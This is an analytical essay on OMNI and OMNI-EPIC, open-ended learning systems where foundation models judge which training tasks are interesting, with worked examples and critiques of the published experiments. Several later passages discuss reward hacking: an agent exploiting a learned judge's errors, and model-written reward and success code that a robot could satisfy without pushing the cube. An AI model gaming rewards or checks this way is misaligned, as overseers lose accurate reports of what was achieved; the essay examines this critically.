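# Letting a foundation model judge what is interesting: does a shifting judgment change an open-ended system's objective?

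## What does it mean to let a model decide what is interesting?

Open-ended search is a line of artificial intelligence research that tries to build programs that keep producing new and learnable things with no fixed end goal. In most machine learning, someone states a problem and a program looks for a solution until it finds one or gets stuck. Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017), in *Open-endedness*, take biological evolution as the standard, since a single run of it produced every living thing and shows no sign of finishing after several billion years. Programs that imitate evolution, by varying candidate solutions and keeping some of them, tend to run out of new things to find after a couple of days.

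A search without an end goal still needs a criterion, a rule for choosing what to try next. For most of the field's history, researchers wrote this rule as a formula. Since 2023, some systems have instead used a foundation model, a large model such as GPT-4 that is trained on broad, mostly human-made data and can be put to many uses through written instructions. The system describes a task in words and asks the model whether the task is interesting. In this role the model is a judge, and each of its answers is a verdict. The best-known examples, OMNI and its successor OMNI-EPIC, come from Jeff Clune's laboratory at the University of British Columbia, but the practice has spread well beyond it. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, reports that a language model now usually decides what is interesting in systems that generate conjectures or research ideas, and that nobody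 knows whether its answers correspond to what people value.

### More learnable tasks than anyone could want

The practical problem comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. In a rich environment, there is no limit to the number of things such an agent could learn. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical agent that spends its whole existence rearranging silverware into slightly new configurations. Each configuration is a task the agent has not done before and can do. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) gives the similar example of an agent that kicks a ball into a goal from one position, then from a little to the left, and so on.

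Difficulty, at least, can be measured. Researchers use learning progress, the recent change in an agent's success rate on a task. OMNI adapts its version from *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (2021), a paper on agents in the block-building game Minecraft. The system tests the agent at intervals and keeps two running estimates of its success rate on each task, one that responds quickly to new results and one that lags behind. Learning progress is the gap between them. When an agent starts getting better at opening doors, the quick estimate rises first, a gap appears, and the system gives the agent more doors to open. Once the agent can open every door, the slow estimate catches up, the gap closes, and the system shifts practice to other tasks. A task far beyond the agent's ability produces no gap, because both estimates stay at zero. OMNI ignores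 the sign of the gap, so the agent also practices skills it is losing.

Learning progress filters out tasks that are too easy or too hard, but it can still favor pointless ones, such as rearranging forks. A new arrangement scores well whenever the agent's success rate on it changes, because learning progress measures how much the agent changes, not whether the change is worthwhile.

To recognise a trivial variant, a system also needs a record of earlier tasks. OMNI-EPIC keeps an archive of tasks, each with a plain-language description, the code for the simulated world in which the agent attempts it, and the outcome. Failed tasks stay in the archive because they show what the agent currently cannot do. Successful ones serve as "stepping stones", the field's term for early achievements that make later ones possible, often in ways nobody could have planned. Since the archive can grow without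 limit and a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, the program shows the model a small selection of past tasks. The model therefore judges whether a task is new only in comparison with that selection.

### Interesting to whom?

In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argue that the products of an open-ended search should be novel as well as learnable, and that both properties hold only relative to an observer. The observer watches the system's artifacts, such as tasks, designs or game strategies, and tries to predict the next ones. The artifacts are novel if, no matter when the observer stopped learning, there would always be later ones that it predicts worse than those before. They are learnable if studying a longer stretch of the past always improves the observer's predictions. A system is open-ended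 for that observer when both conditions hold.

Hughes and colleagues illustrate this with a machine that designs aircraft. The designs may well be new to a mouse, but a mouse can't learn anything from them. An alien with vast knowledge of aerospace understands them all and finds nothing novel in them. A student of aerospace engineering finds them both surprising and instructive, so the machine is open-ended for the student, even though the machine and its designs are the same for all three observers.

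The definition does not use the word "interesting". Interestingness enters through the observer's loss function, the rule by which it scores its own prediction errors. For example, a research student who follows a rival laboratory's papers cares about predicting their methods but not their fonts. On this account, the observer's choice of what counts as an error determines what it finds interesting. Stanley and colleagues had made a looser version of this point using bicycle gears, which look like an innovation only in a world with hills and to people who care about getting up them.

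The observer described so far is outside the system. But people who build an open-ended system want it to steer towards things that observer will value, so it needs something inside to stand in for the observer. Hughes and colleagues call this a proxy observer. OMNI and the older systems differ in what they use as the proxy.

### Formulas for novelty, and what replaced them

The most influential formula is novelty search. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) argued that rewarding a program for getting closer to its goal can lead it into a dead end, because the useful intermediate steps may look nothing like the goal. Their example is the woven finger trap, which loosens only when the wearer pushes inward, seemingly the wrong direction. Novelty search drops the goal and keeps candidates that behave differently from those already seen. In a deceptive maze, it found the exit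 in fewer attempts than a search that rewarded approaching the exit. Simulated two-legged robots selected only for novelty also walked further than robots selected for walking. In both experiments, though, a person first had to decide which differences in behaviour should count.

The hand-written formulas disappointed as general measures of what is worth doing. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) reviews the main ones. Rewarding an agent for rare experiences works in a small closed world until the agent has seen everything equally often, and then learning stalls. In a large world, how rare an experience is depends entirely on which experiences the programmer treats as the same. Rewarding the agent for whatever it predicts badly attracts it to pure noise, which stays unpredictable and teaches it nothing. Researchers call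 this the noisy-TV problem, and *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested it by putting a television in a maze and giving agents an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, although in long runs some agents did come to reach the maze's reward consistently. Zhang and colleagues see such cases as instances of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An agent rewarded for novelty can produce any number of trivial solutions that differ only on the surface. In automated mathematics, *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025) found that a novelty measure did about as badly as random choice at rediscovering known mathematical entities. In the same experiments, however, an evolutionary search wrote measures as short programs and refined them by trial, and these rediscovered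 roughly two to five times as many entities as the novelty measure did. The evidence is therefore stronger against formulas that people composed from general ideas about novelty than against formulas in general.

Zhang and colleagues went further and stopped trying to define interestingness. They reasoned that people constantly write about what interests and bores them, so a model trained on a vast amount of human writing should already have learned the distinction. They compare interestingness to hard-core pornography, which Justice Potter Stewart of the US Supreme Court declined to define while saying that he knew it when he saw it. OMNI gives the model a description of the environment and of what the agent can already do, and prompts it to judge which further tasks people would find interesting to learn. Training then concentrates on tasks that the model judges interesting and that also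 show learning progress.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that this has worked in practice but doubt how far it will extend. Their first objection is that such a system selects what a human would want to learn next, which may not help a machine that has different knowledge and learns differently. Their second is that a language model has no special insight into what it is close to learning itself. The second objection hardly matters in OMNI, because the judge and the learner are separate programs and the judge receives an explicit list of what the learner has accomplished. The first is more serious, but how serious depends on the domain. Human judgment about which kitchen chores merely repeat others is probably good enough for an agent in a simulated kitchen, but there may be no human judgment to draw on in a branch of mathematics that no human has explored.

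Outside researchers raised related doubts in *Can we train AI to be creative?*, a Science News report on OMNI-EPIC. Jakob Foerster of the University of Oxford said that the system was not truly open-ended, because its models had learned from human data and were now static. Julian Togelius of New York University called language models "super normie", but suggested that a pull towards the average might help by favouring tasks that are novel but not too novel. A static model limits what the search can produce, but updating it would also change the criterion for what is interesting.

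Whatever its faults, novelty search uses a formula that anyone can read, apply to a task by hand and get the same answer from next year. Replacing the formula with a model's judgment gave up that property. OMNI's instructions to the model can also be read, but they deliberately leave "interesting" undefined, so the model's replies determine what counts as interesting case by case.

### Reward, criterion and purpose

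The "objective" of such a system can mean the reward on a task, the criterion that selects tasks, or the designers' purpose in building the system. OMNI-EPIC makes the three easy to distinguish. For a task in which a robot must kick a ball at a moving target, a model writes code that gives reward when the ball hits. For a task in which the robot must steer the ball around the target, the simulated world can stay the same while the code subtracts reward for any contact. Each reward belongs to a single task and governs what the agent learns there. The criterion doesn't change that reward but determines which tasks are used. A judge compares each proposed task with similar ones in the archive, and the system either trains an agent on it or discards it. The designers' purpose is what Faldor and colleagues wanted from the system, which was agents that master an ever-growing range of worthwhile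 skills.

Suppose the judge starts to reject ball games. The reward code for ball games already in the archive stays the same, and an agent that trains on one earns the same reward as before. The designers' goals don't change either. But no new ball games reach training, and after enough rounds the system has a different collection of skills. Agents could also collect full reward on every task while the tasks drift away from anything the designers would have cared about.

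In one recent experiment, a change of criterion does not appear to have changed the objective. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes an automated research agent that searched for ways to reduce faults in language models, including sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. In one variant, a proposal went forward to training only if a judge, Claude Sonnet 5, rated its surprise above 60 on a fixed scale. The paper treats this as a filter on what enters the search, not a change to the objective. That seems right, because the same benchmarks scored every proposal that got through. With the filter, the winning methods were considerably more novel than those of the unfiltered search, and they also scored better on sycophancy.

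An open-ended system has no such benchmark beyond the filter. In *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) say that these systems do not optimise any fixed, explicitly specified objective. This could mean that a change in the judge has no objective to alter, or equally that the judge's criterion is the nearest thing the system has to an objective, since no other standard is in place.

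Under the definition of open-endedness that Hughes and colleagues give, the observer's predictions should change as it learns. A task that was interesting last week may rightly be dull today, which is why Herrmann and Schmidhuber call interestingness a "moving target". The loss function, however, has to be fixed in advance and without knowledge of the system. Otherwise an observer could declare any system open-ended by ignoring its output and attending to the observer's own inventions. By that test, if a model's verdict changes because the agent has mastered a task, the criterion is working as intended, but if it changes because someone has reworded the question or installed a newer model, the standard itself may have changed. The verdict alone does not show which of these has happened. If the criterion is whatever a model answers, and the answers can change while the reward code and the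 designers' wishes stay the same, has the system's objective changed too?

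## How does OMNI use a model's verdicts to choose training tasks?

In OMNI, the judge influences the finished agent only through how often the agent practises each task. The program alternates practice with tests. After testing, it gives every task a weight based on learning progress, cuts the weight of any task the judge labels boring, and picks the next practice tasks at random in proportion to the weights. Zhang and colleagues built OMNI in 2023 with GPT-3 as the first judge. Far stronger models exist now, so the experiments matter mainly as the origin of the idea, but the procedure is simple enough that a reader can work out by hand how a changed verdict affects it.

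### From test results to weights

OMNI computes learning progress without a foundation model, using a quick and a slow estimate of the agent's success rate on each task, *r* and *g*. Both are exponential moving averages, so each update mixes a little of the newest figure into the old average. The quick estimate averages the test results, and the slow one averages the quick one. OMNI also rescales success rates against those of an agent that acts at random, so that it does not count tasks that random actions often complete as skills.

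The program does not use the plain difference between *r* and *g*. The goal in *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*, the Minecraft paper behind this measure, was to teach an agent as many tasks as possible and not a few tasks very well. Its formula therefore gives extra weight to progress on tasks where success is still rare. It first passes each estimate through a function *f*, with a constant θ that sets how strong the effect is:

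f(p) = (1 − θ)p / (p + θ(1 − 2p))

learning progress = |f(r) − f(g)|

With θ at 0.1, a gap between 10% and 20% success counts as learning progress of about 0.19, while a gap between 80% and 90% counts as only 0.015. The vertical bars discard the sign, so falling success counts as well as rising success. In the Minecraft experiments, agents that practised only tasks with rising success repeatedly forgot many items and then rediscovered them, and counting falling success as well prevented this. The Minecraft paper plots only one run of each method, because each run took 21 days on 32 graphics processors and the results varied little between runs.

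Learning progress on a task falls to zero once the agent's success rate settles. A simpler rule that picks tasks with intermediate success rates may keep assigning a task the agent can no longer improve at. In the Minecraft paper's example, an agent can collect jungle planks only if it starts the game in a jungle. If it starts there one time in five, even a perfect agent succeeds only 20% of the time.

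### What OMNI asks the judge

The model judges tasks from text alone. Its prompt describes the environment, lists the tasks the agent does well, and gives a few sample answers to show what kind of answer is wanted, a technique called few-shot prompting. The samples also narrow the meaning of "interesting", which the prompts otherwise leave open. In the prompt for Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, Zhang and colleagues included samples that mark numerical repeats as boring, so GPT-3 did not have to work out unaided that collecting six pieces of wood adds little to collecting one. The model may well have learned human ideas of what is boring from its training data, as Zhang and colleagues suppose, but in Crafter they also supplied part of the criterion by hand.

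OMNI builds the list of tasks "done well" step by step, starting with the tasks that have the highest success rates. The task with the highest rate joins the list without a verdict. OMNI then shows the judge the current list, describes it as what the agent does well, and asks about other tasks. Only those that the judge finds interesting join the list. Earlier verdicts can therefore affect what later prompts contain. For instance, if the judge wrongly judges "collect 2 wood" interesting, later prompts include it among the tasks the agent does well.

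The order of the tasks also affects which ones are kept. An agent that can collect five pieces of wood can nearly always collect one, so the one-piece task should normally have the higher success rate and reach the list first. The judge then has to classify the five-piece task for an agent that can already collect one piece, and "boring" is an easy answer. If noise in the tests put the five-piece task first, the judge would probably classify the one-piece task as "boring" instead, and the basic task would be the one removed.

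In the published experiments, the models' verdicts could not change between training runs, because Zhang and colleagues stored the answers and reused them. Their public code includes a folder of processed GPT-3 predictions. Reusing answers saves money and makes the runs repeatable. Repeated runs therefore show how much the results vary with randomness in the agent and the generated game worlds, but not how much they would vary if the model answered the same question differently on another day.

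### What one verdict does to the weights

Once the judge has answered, OMNI multiplies the weight of each boring task by 0.001 and leaves the interesting ones alone. It then divides every weight by the total, so that the results add up to 1 and can serve as probabilities. If *w* is a task's weight from learning progress, and *v* is 1 for an interesting task and 0.001 for a boring one, then:

share of practice = (w × v) / (sum of w × v over all tasks)

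Suppose the agent has fully mastered collecting one piece of wood. That task is first on the judge's list and shows no further learning progress. Three other tasks still show progress. Collecting two pieces of wood and collecting three pieces have a weight of 0.4 each, and making a wooden pickaxe has a weight of 0.2. For simplicity, every other task has zero weight. Based on learning progress alone, the pickaxe would get 20% of the practice.

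Now the judge labels the two wood tasks boring and the pickaxe interesting. The weight of each wood task drops to 0.0004, the pickaxe's weight stays at 0.2, and the total is 0.2008. The pickaxe's share is 0.2 divided by 0.2008, or about 99.6%. If the judge instead labels all three tasks boring, the pickaxe's weight drops to 0.0002, the total drops to 0.001, and the pickaxe's share returns to 20%. The agent's abilities, the test results and the reward for making a pickaxe are the same in both cases.

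The share returns to exactly 20% because all three tasks now have the same multiplier, which cancels out. Labelling every task boring therefore has the same effect as labelling every task interesting, and the program chooses tasks by learning progress alone. Verdicts affect the choice only when they differ between tasks. If the judge had labelled only the pickaxe and the three-piece wood task interesting, the wood task would have received two thirds of the practice and the pickaxe one third.

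In a larger pool, a rejected task loses more and each remaining interesting task gains less. With 15 interesting and 90 boring tasks, all with the same learning progress, each interesting task gets about 6.6% of the practice. When the judge reclassifies one of them as boring, its share drops to about 0.007%, while each of the other 14 gains only half a percentage point. The agent has effectively stopped practising that task, but someone watching only the overall pattern of practice could easily miss the change.

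### The experiments

The filter got its most controlled test in Crafter, a game in which the agent sees a small window onto a generated landscape, gathers resources and crafts tools. Harder items need easier ones first, often several times over. At the start of each episode, the program gives the agent a task in words, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for completing it. Zhang and colleagues removed the survival part of the game, with its enemies and need for food, and kept 15 of the 22 original tasks as the interesting ones. They then added 90 boring tasks, which repeat an interesting task between two and ten times, such as "collect 7 wood". Finally, they added 1,023 tasks to represent things far beyond the agent's current ability, and assumed that its success rate on these was always zero.

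The experiment compared OMNI with an agent that used learning progress alone and with an agent that picked every task with equal probability. Each method had ten runs with different random seeds. Later experiments used two more environments, BabyAI and AI2-THOR. In BabyAI, an agent moves through a grid of rooms and follows written instructions such as "go to a red ball", which may require it to open a locked door first. AI2-THOR is a realistic three-dimensional simulation, and the experiment used one of its kitchens.

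| Environment | Model | Tasks learned with OMNI | Learning progress only | Uniform sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter | GPT-3 | 82 | 55 | 4 |
| BabyAI | GPT-4 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| AI2-THOR kitchen | GPT-4 | 13 | 2 | 0 |

OMNI came first in all three environments. Its large lead over uniform sampling in Crafter comes mostly from learning progress, not the judge. About 91% of the 1,128 tasks there are impossible by construction, so an agent that samples uniformly spends most of its time failing. Learning progress removes those tasks without a language model. The judge's contribution is the difference between OMNI's 82 and the 55 for learning progress alone.

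Only 15 Crafter tasks count as interesting, so at least 67 of the 82 tasks that the OMNI agents learned were boring. The agents mostly succeeded at tasks that the filter was meant to steer them away from, probably because a player who has learned to find and chop wood can do it again, and the harder crafting tasks require repeated gathering anyway. This supports the practical case for the filter, since an agent that practises the 15 distinct tasks seems to pick up many of the repeats along the way. But it also means that the number of tasks learned measures how much the agent learned, not how interesting its skills were.

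OMNI used GPT-3 in Crafter and GPT-4 in BabyAI because GPT-3 was the most advanced language model available when the Crafter experiments ran, and the BabyAI experiments came later. Since the environment changed along with the model, the results cannot show the effect of replacing the judge within a single environment.

The kitchen experiment differs more fundamentally from the other two because it has no fixed list of tasks. GPT-4 proposes the tasks, so its judgment of what is interesting takes effect when it writes them. A task it never proposes is never practiced or recorded, whereas a boring task in Crafter keeps a thousandth of its weight and stays on a list that anyone can inspect. The kitchen result is also harder to interpret, because there is no list of everything worth learning in a kitchen to compare the 13 tasks with.

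### How good was the judge?

To find out how much a perfect judge would help, Zhang and colleagues replaced the model with an "oracle" that applies the experimenters' own labels. In Crafter, agents trained with GPT-3's verdicts did nearly as well as agents trained with the oracle's, so any mistakes GPT-3 made had little effect on the agents' performance.

Before training began, the experimenters decided which 15 tasks were interesting and that repeats were boring. The near-tie therefore shows that the model's verdicts matched those of the people who designed the test. An oracle built from their labels cannot show whether the verdicts would also match those of players of the game, or of people who had never discussed open-ended learning. The result is weaker still because the sample answers in the prompt had already shown GPT-3 how the experimenters wanted it to treat repeats.

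In another Crafter setting, which includes synonyms (tasks that restate existing ones in different words), the judge and the oracle disagreed until Zhang and colleagues reworded the prompt. That was a reasonable fix, but they could tell the prompt needed fixing only because they had labels to compare the verdicts with. A search that invents its own tasks has no such labels, and a badly worded prompt would go on producing verdicts that look just as confident.

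Recognising repeats may not require a judge. Zhang and colleagues also tried a formula based on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent pieces of text so that similar texts get similar numbers. The formula tied with the judge on the repeats, which is not very surprising, since "collect 2 wood" and "collect 3 wood" differ by a single character. The most controlled of the OMNI experiments therefore tested the judge on a distinction that a formula can also draw. Crafter's repeats offer little evidence for or against the paper's larger claim that a model can recognise what is worthwhile where no formula can.

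### Results from other laboratories

Sullivan, Pégoud and colleagues (2024) independently reimplemented OMNI in *Syllabus*, a software library of methods for choosing training tasks. In Crafter, their version matched the original code's success rates throughout training, so OMNI's advantage over learning progress is unlikely to have come from a quirk in the first implementation.

Sullivan and colleagues also tested a rule that weights each task by p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. The weight is zero for tasks that the agent always fails or always completes, and highest for tasks where it succeeds half the time. This rule has the jungle-planks problem, yet in Crafter it did significantly better than learning progress. Sullivan and colleagues report that adding OMNI's filter to this rule did not work well in practice. The benefit of asking a model what is interesting therefore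 seems to depend on the rule that the verdicts modify, so the gain from 55 to 82 tasks may not carry over to other rules.

They also had to leave OMNI out of their other environments. In those games, a "task" is a generated level or map identified only by a number, and a language model can't judge from the number whether one level is more interesting than another. Crafter suits OMNI because someone has already divided the game into goals with short English names. That division determines much of what the model can prefer before it judges any task.

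Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, object that methods like OMNI do not model how training on one task affects learning on others. Making a crafting table may be dull in itself but still be the most useful task to practise, because many other skills depend on it. Their method instead has a language model estimate, before training starts, how much each task would help with another, as a number between 0 and 1. The program then favours tasks that show learning progress and also lead to other unsolved tasks.

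Pappalardo and colleagues keep the importance of a task separate from the model's predictions. They measure success as a weighted sum of the agent's final performance on all tasks, with the weights stated in advance as part of the problem. If the language model wrongly predicts that tables lead to pickaxes, the agent wastes some practice, but the measure of success stays the same. OMNI has no separate weights. Zhang and colleagues explain "interesting" as roughly "worthwhile to learn and sufficiently novel", so a single verdict covers both how much a task matters and how much it adds to what the agent can do. When a verdict changes, we can't tell from the verdict alone which of the two has changed.

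On 256 goals in Craftax, a larger relative of Crafter, the dependency map helped most when the agent was training towards one chosen goal. Across the full set of goals, the gains were modest for an agent limited to basic actions and larger for one that could reuse learned behaviours. A language model may not be necessary in this family of games. *Anchor-and-Harvest Curriculum* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used hand-written rules that draw on detailed knowledge of the game, and its scores in the full version of Craftax were comparable to those reported for training levels written by language models.

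### Practice and reward

In OMNI, the judge's verdict does not change the reward for a task on the fixed list. Completing a pickaxe task in Crafter earns a reward of 1 whether the judge labels the task interesting or boring. The agent does not observe the verdict and cannot earn more by behaving in ways the judge would label interesting.

Over a whole training run, though, the verdicts do change what the agent is rewarded for. Each Crafter task is in effect its own reward function, so Sullivan and colleagues describe the method as a curriculum over reward functions. The agent's overall average reward is a weighted average of its average rewards on the individual tasks, where each task's weight is its share of practice. The judge's verdicts change these weights. In the worked example, one changed verdict reduces the pickaxe task's weight from 99.6% to 20%, and the learning algorithm adjusts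 the agent to suit the new mix of tasks.

Other systems connect the judgment to the reward directly. In *SENSEI* (2025), a model that can interpret images annotates what an agent encounters, and the program turns those annotations into a reward for interestingness. The agent gains by reaching situations that the model rates highly, so it has a reason to find and exploit the model's errors. OMNI's agent has no such reason while it works through a fixed list of tasks. However, Zhang and colleagues warn that Goodhart's law could affect a learned judge too, and they propose human feedback as a remedy.

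In Crafter, OMNI's judge can influence which tasks the agent practices without changing their rewards, because people wrote both the tasks and the rewards beforehand. A system that invents new tasks also needs a way to set their rewards, and in OMNI-EPIC, Faldor and colleagues used a model for this too.

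## What does OMNI-EPIC hand over to the model beyond choosing tasks?

OMNI-EPIC starts with a physics simulator, a robot and three short task descriptions, and foundation models supply most of the rest. One model invents a task, builds its environment, and writes the reward and the test for success. Another model can reject the task before any agent trains on it.

OMNI-EPIC also relies on the model to estimate difficulty. OMNI measured learning progress from test results. In OMNI-EPIC, Faldor and colleagues instead show the model some tasks that agents have learned and some that they have failed to learn, and prompt it to propose a task of suitable difficulty. Training an agent on the task is the only check on the model's estimate.

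| Decision | OMNI in Crafter | OMNI-EPIC |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks exist | People | Model |
| What the simulated world contains | People | Model, within one simulator |
| Reward for a task | People | Code written by a model |
| Whether a task is learnable | Formula applied to test results | Model, from past successes and failures |
| Whether a task is interesting | Model | One model when proposing, another when checking |
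| Whether the agent succeeded | People | Code written by a model |

### One cycle, step by step

At the start of each cycle, the program picks a random task from the archive and retrieves the tasks most similar to it, up to five that agents learned and five that they failed. It measures similarity by comparing embeddings of each task's description and code. Faldor and colleagues chose similar tasks over dissimilar ones to give the model stepping stones to build on.

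Claude 3 Opus reads these examples and describes the next task in words. In a separate call, the same model turns the description into Python code. The code must contain separate functions to place the robot and the objects at the start, advance the world by one step, compute the reward, end the attempt, and report success. If the code does not run, the model receives the error message and tries again, up to five times, before the program drops the task.

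The second judge, GPT-4o, then compares the finished task with its ten nearest neighbours in the archive, because the first model may have proposed a near-copy of a task that was missing from its prompt. Faldor and colleagues liken this check to a researcher searching the literature after having an idea. GPT-4o writes out its reasoning and then answers yes or no.

The prompt OMNI-EPIC uses to judge tasks lists five grounds for calling a task interesting, and any one of them is enough. The task may be novel, creative or surprising, "fun or engaging to watch", not too easy for the robot, or "useful according to humans". A task that largely repeats an old one can therefore pass because it is fun to watch, and the final "yes" does not show which ground decided it. The prompt also lists all earlier tasks under one heading, without separating those the robot has learned from those it has failed,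 although whether a new task is too easy depends on what the robot can already do.

When the judge rejects a task, the program discards it and requests another. Unlike a failed task, a rejected one adds nothing to later prompts. Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that the first model could alternate between kinds of tasks that the judge keeps rejecting, but they consider this unlikely because the process has enough randomness.

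If the judge accepts the task, an agent trains on it for two million steps, which takes about an hour on two graphics processors. The agent starts with a copy of the policy, or learned behaviour, that solved the most similar earlier task. Each agent specialises in one task, so the system builds up a population of specialists. After training, the success function checks whether the agent solved the task. If it didn't, a model can revise the task once, for example by changing the reward or simplifying the world. If the agent still fails, the program stores the task as failed and begins the next cycle.

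### How one result leads to the next task

One of the three starting tasks was to cross a bridge with gaps. Early in one run, the model proposed a bridge without gaps whose five segments rise and fall, so that the robot has to time its jumps. Agents learned to cross both. The model then combined the two into a bridge with six moving segments and one-metre gaps between them. The agent started with the policy from the five-segment bridge and learned to cross this one too.

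Failed tasks also influence what the model proposes. In the same run, an agent could not learn to push a box across a moving bridge, and later tasks about crossing platforms over water or lava involved no pushing. That sequence alone could be a coincidence, but Faldor and colleagues also tried a run that left failed tasks out of the model's input, and there the model proposed tasks much like those that agents had already failed. Agents learned 7 tasks in that run, compared with 16 in the standard one.

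The model can also change a task's rules after the agent fails it. One obstacle course had ten rocks and trees scattered at random, and the attempt ended as soon as the robot hit one. After the agent failed, the model wrote a version with nine obstacles on a regular grid and let the robot continue after a collision. The goal was still to reach the far platform. The model had made the course easier partly by changing which mistakes ended the attempt. In Crafter, the people who wrote the game made that decision.

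### Who decides that a task is solved?

The reward trains the robot, and the success check determines whether it has completed the task. If the task is to run forward, the robot might receive reward for speed at every step, so that it learns quickly, while the check only tests whether it has passed a certain line. Faldor and colleagues argue that because the agent doesn't learn from the check, the check is less open to reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward without doing what the designers meant.

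That argument covers an agent that finds a loophole in a sound reward, but not a mistake that the reward and the success check share. Here one model writes both in the same piece of code. In one published task, the robot must push a cube into a target zone, but the variable named for the distance from the cube to the zone actually holds the distance from the robot to the zone. The reward uses this distance, and the success check contains the same error. A robot that walked into the zone without the cube would earn the reward for pushing and pass the check.

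Other published tasks have similar mismatches. In one, the robot must climb onto a box and then jump on top of a wall, but the check passes as soon as the robot touches the wall anywhere. In a dodgeball task, the description requires the robot to survive for 60 seconds, but the code requires only 16. The check can also be stricter than the description. In the task with a bridge that has gaps and moving segments, the description says the robot must reach the end platform, which is three metres across, but the check requires it to come within 25 centimetres of the platform's centre.

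To see how often the automatic checks agree with people, Faldor and colleagues showed 50 participants videos of robots attempting tasks, along with the task descriptions. The participants' judgments of whether the robot had completed the task matched the automatic check 72.7% of the time. The researchers don't report whether the checks more often passed failed attempts or rejected successful ones. They also didn't ask participants whether the tasks were interesting.

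A check may not affect how an agent learns its current task, but an error in it affects what later agents learn. If a check wrongly passes an agent, the archive lists a skill that no agent has, the model proposes harder tasks that build on it, and later agents may start from a policy that never worked. If a check wrongly fails an agent, the model may avoid something the robot can do.

Faldor and colleagues considered a different kind of check, in which a model assesses images of the robot's attempt. They found the vision models of the time too inaccurate, but expected them to become usable. Such a check would still depend on a model's judgment, but it could catch the robot that left its cube behind because it would not rely on the faulty distance.

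### What the runs showed

The most eye-catching results come from a 200-iteration run in which no agent trained. Faldor and colleagues assumed that every task could be solved, because training on each one would have taken too long. From three starting tasks, the system generated football with moving goalkeepers, search and rescue in a two-storey building, and table service in a busy restaurant. Jeff Clune told Science News that the restaurant was his favourite. The team stopped the experiment because of the cost of computing.

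This run is good evidence that the models can keep inventing varied tasks for at least 200 rounds. It cannot show that a robot could learn them, and some look out of reach. The published prompt describes a robot that can push objects but cannot pick up, carry or stack them, and it forbids tasks that need those skills. Yet the restaurant task requires the robot to stack dishes neatly, and a construction-site task requires it to pick up 15 pieces of debris. The construction-site code counts touching a piece as picking it up. Because the run assumes success, such tasks enter the archive as solved, and later proposals can build on abilities that no robot has shown.

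Five shorter runs did include training. In the one that Faldor and colleagues describe most fully, agents learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the second judge rejected 1. The agents built on earlier skills. Across five repetitions with 25 tasks each, agents that started from earlier policies learned a median of 63.2% of the tasks, while agents that trained from scratch for the same number of steps learned 36.8%. This comparison relies on the success checks but not on any judgment of what is interesting.

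The single rejection suggests that most of the selection happens before the second judge evaluates any tasks, since the first model is already prompted to propose an interesting one. As in OMNI's kitchen experiment, there is no verdict to study for tasks that the model never proposes.

Two smaller experiments show how much a proposal depends on the prompt. When the program chose example tasks at random instead of by similarity, agents learned only 5 tasks. When Faldor and colleagues removed the request for learnable tasks from the first model's prompt, agents learned none. But they also added a request for rich environments with many different objects, which may have made the tasks harder, so the second result is less clear evidence that the model can judge difficulty. Each result also comes from a single run, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

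### Does asking for interesting tasks make a difference?

Faldor and colleagues compared the full system with two reduced versions. One had no archive. The other had no second judge, and its prompt to the first model did not ask for interesting tasks. They call this version "Learning Progress Only", but it only keeps the instruction to propose learnable tasks and does not calculate learning progress as OMNI does. Because it removes both the request for interesting tasks and the second judge, the comparison cannot show how much each contributes.

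Their first measure is diversity. They converted every task's description and code into an embedding, reduced the embeddings to two dimensions, and laid a grid over the map. A method scores one point for each cell that contains at least one of its tasks. They ran each method three times, in long runs without training. The full system filled significantly more cells than either reduced version, both on this grid and on coarser ones.

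The difference may well be real, but three runs are very few for a significance test. Faldor and colleagues used the Mann-Whitney test, which compares the rank order of the runs. Three runs of one method and three of another can be ordered by method in only 20 ways, so chance alone would rank every run of the full system above every run of its rival 1 time in 20. An exact one-sided test therefore can't give a p-value below 0.05, and a two-sided test can't go below 0.10. A standard approximation meant for larger samples gives 0.0495 for that outcome, which may explain the reported "p < 0.05". In the shorter runs with training, the differences in diversity were in the same direction but were not always significant.

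The diversity measure is the more independent of the two measures because it never uses the judge's verdicts. It isn't fully separate from the system, though, because the same embedding model also selects the neighbours that go into the prompts. It also doesn't measure worth, so a pointless task with an unusual description can fill an empty cell as well as a valuable one can.

### A measure of the same kind as the selector

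The second measure of progress, ANNECS-OMNI, builds on an earlier score called ANNECS (Accumulated Number of Novel Environments Created and Solved). ANNECS counts tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard when the system created them and that the system eventually solves. Faldor and colleagues wanted to leave out dull tasks, so ANNECS-OMNI counts a task only if a foundation model also judges it interesting compared with the tasks already solved.

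Measuring progress with a model makes sense if language models have absorbed human ideas of what is interesting, as Zhang and colleagues suppose. But OMNI-EPIC also uses a model to select tasks, so the score can't show whether that assumption is right. If models generally overrate tasks with many moving parts, the first model would propose such tasks, the second would accept them, and the measuring model would count them as progress, so the score would keep rising even if people found the tasks tedious.

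Over five runs of each version with training, the full system scored significantly higher on ANNECS-OMNI than both reduced versions. Faldor and colleagues also report that ANNECS and ANNECS-OMNI gave identical results for the full system, which they take to mean that every task the agents learned was interesting. It also means that the condition ANNECS-OMNI adds excluded nothing. This is to be expected when a model has already screened the tasks for the same quality, so the agreement shows that the models are consistent with each other but not that they are correct.

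The full system also beat the reduced versions on plain ANNECS, which doesn't depend on any judgment of whether tasks are interesting. I find this result more persuasive because it suggests that asking for interesting tasks helped the system produce more tasks that agents could learn. But code written by a model still determines which tasks count as solved, and people disagreed with that code in more than a quarter of cases.

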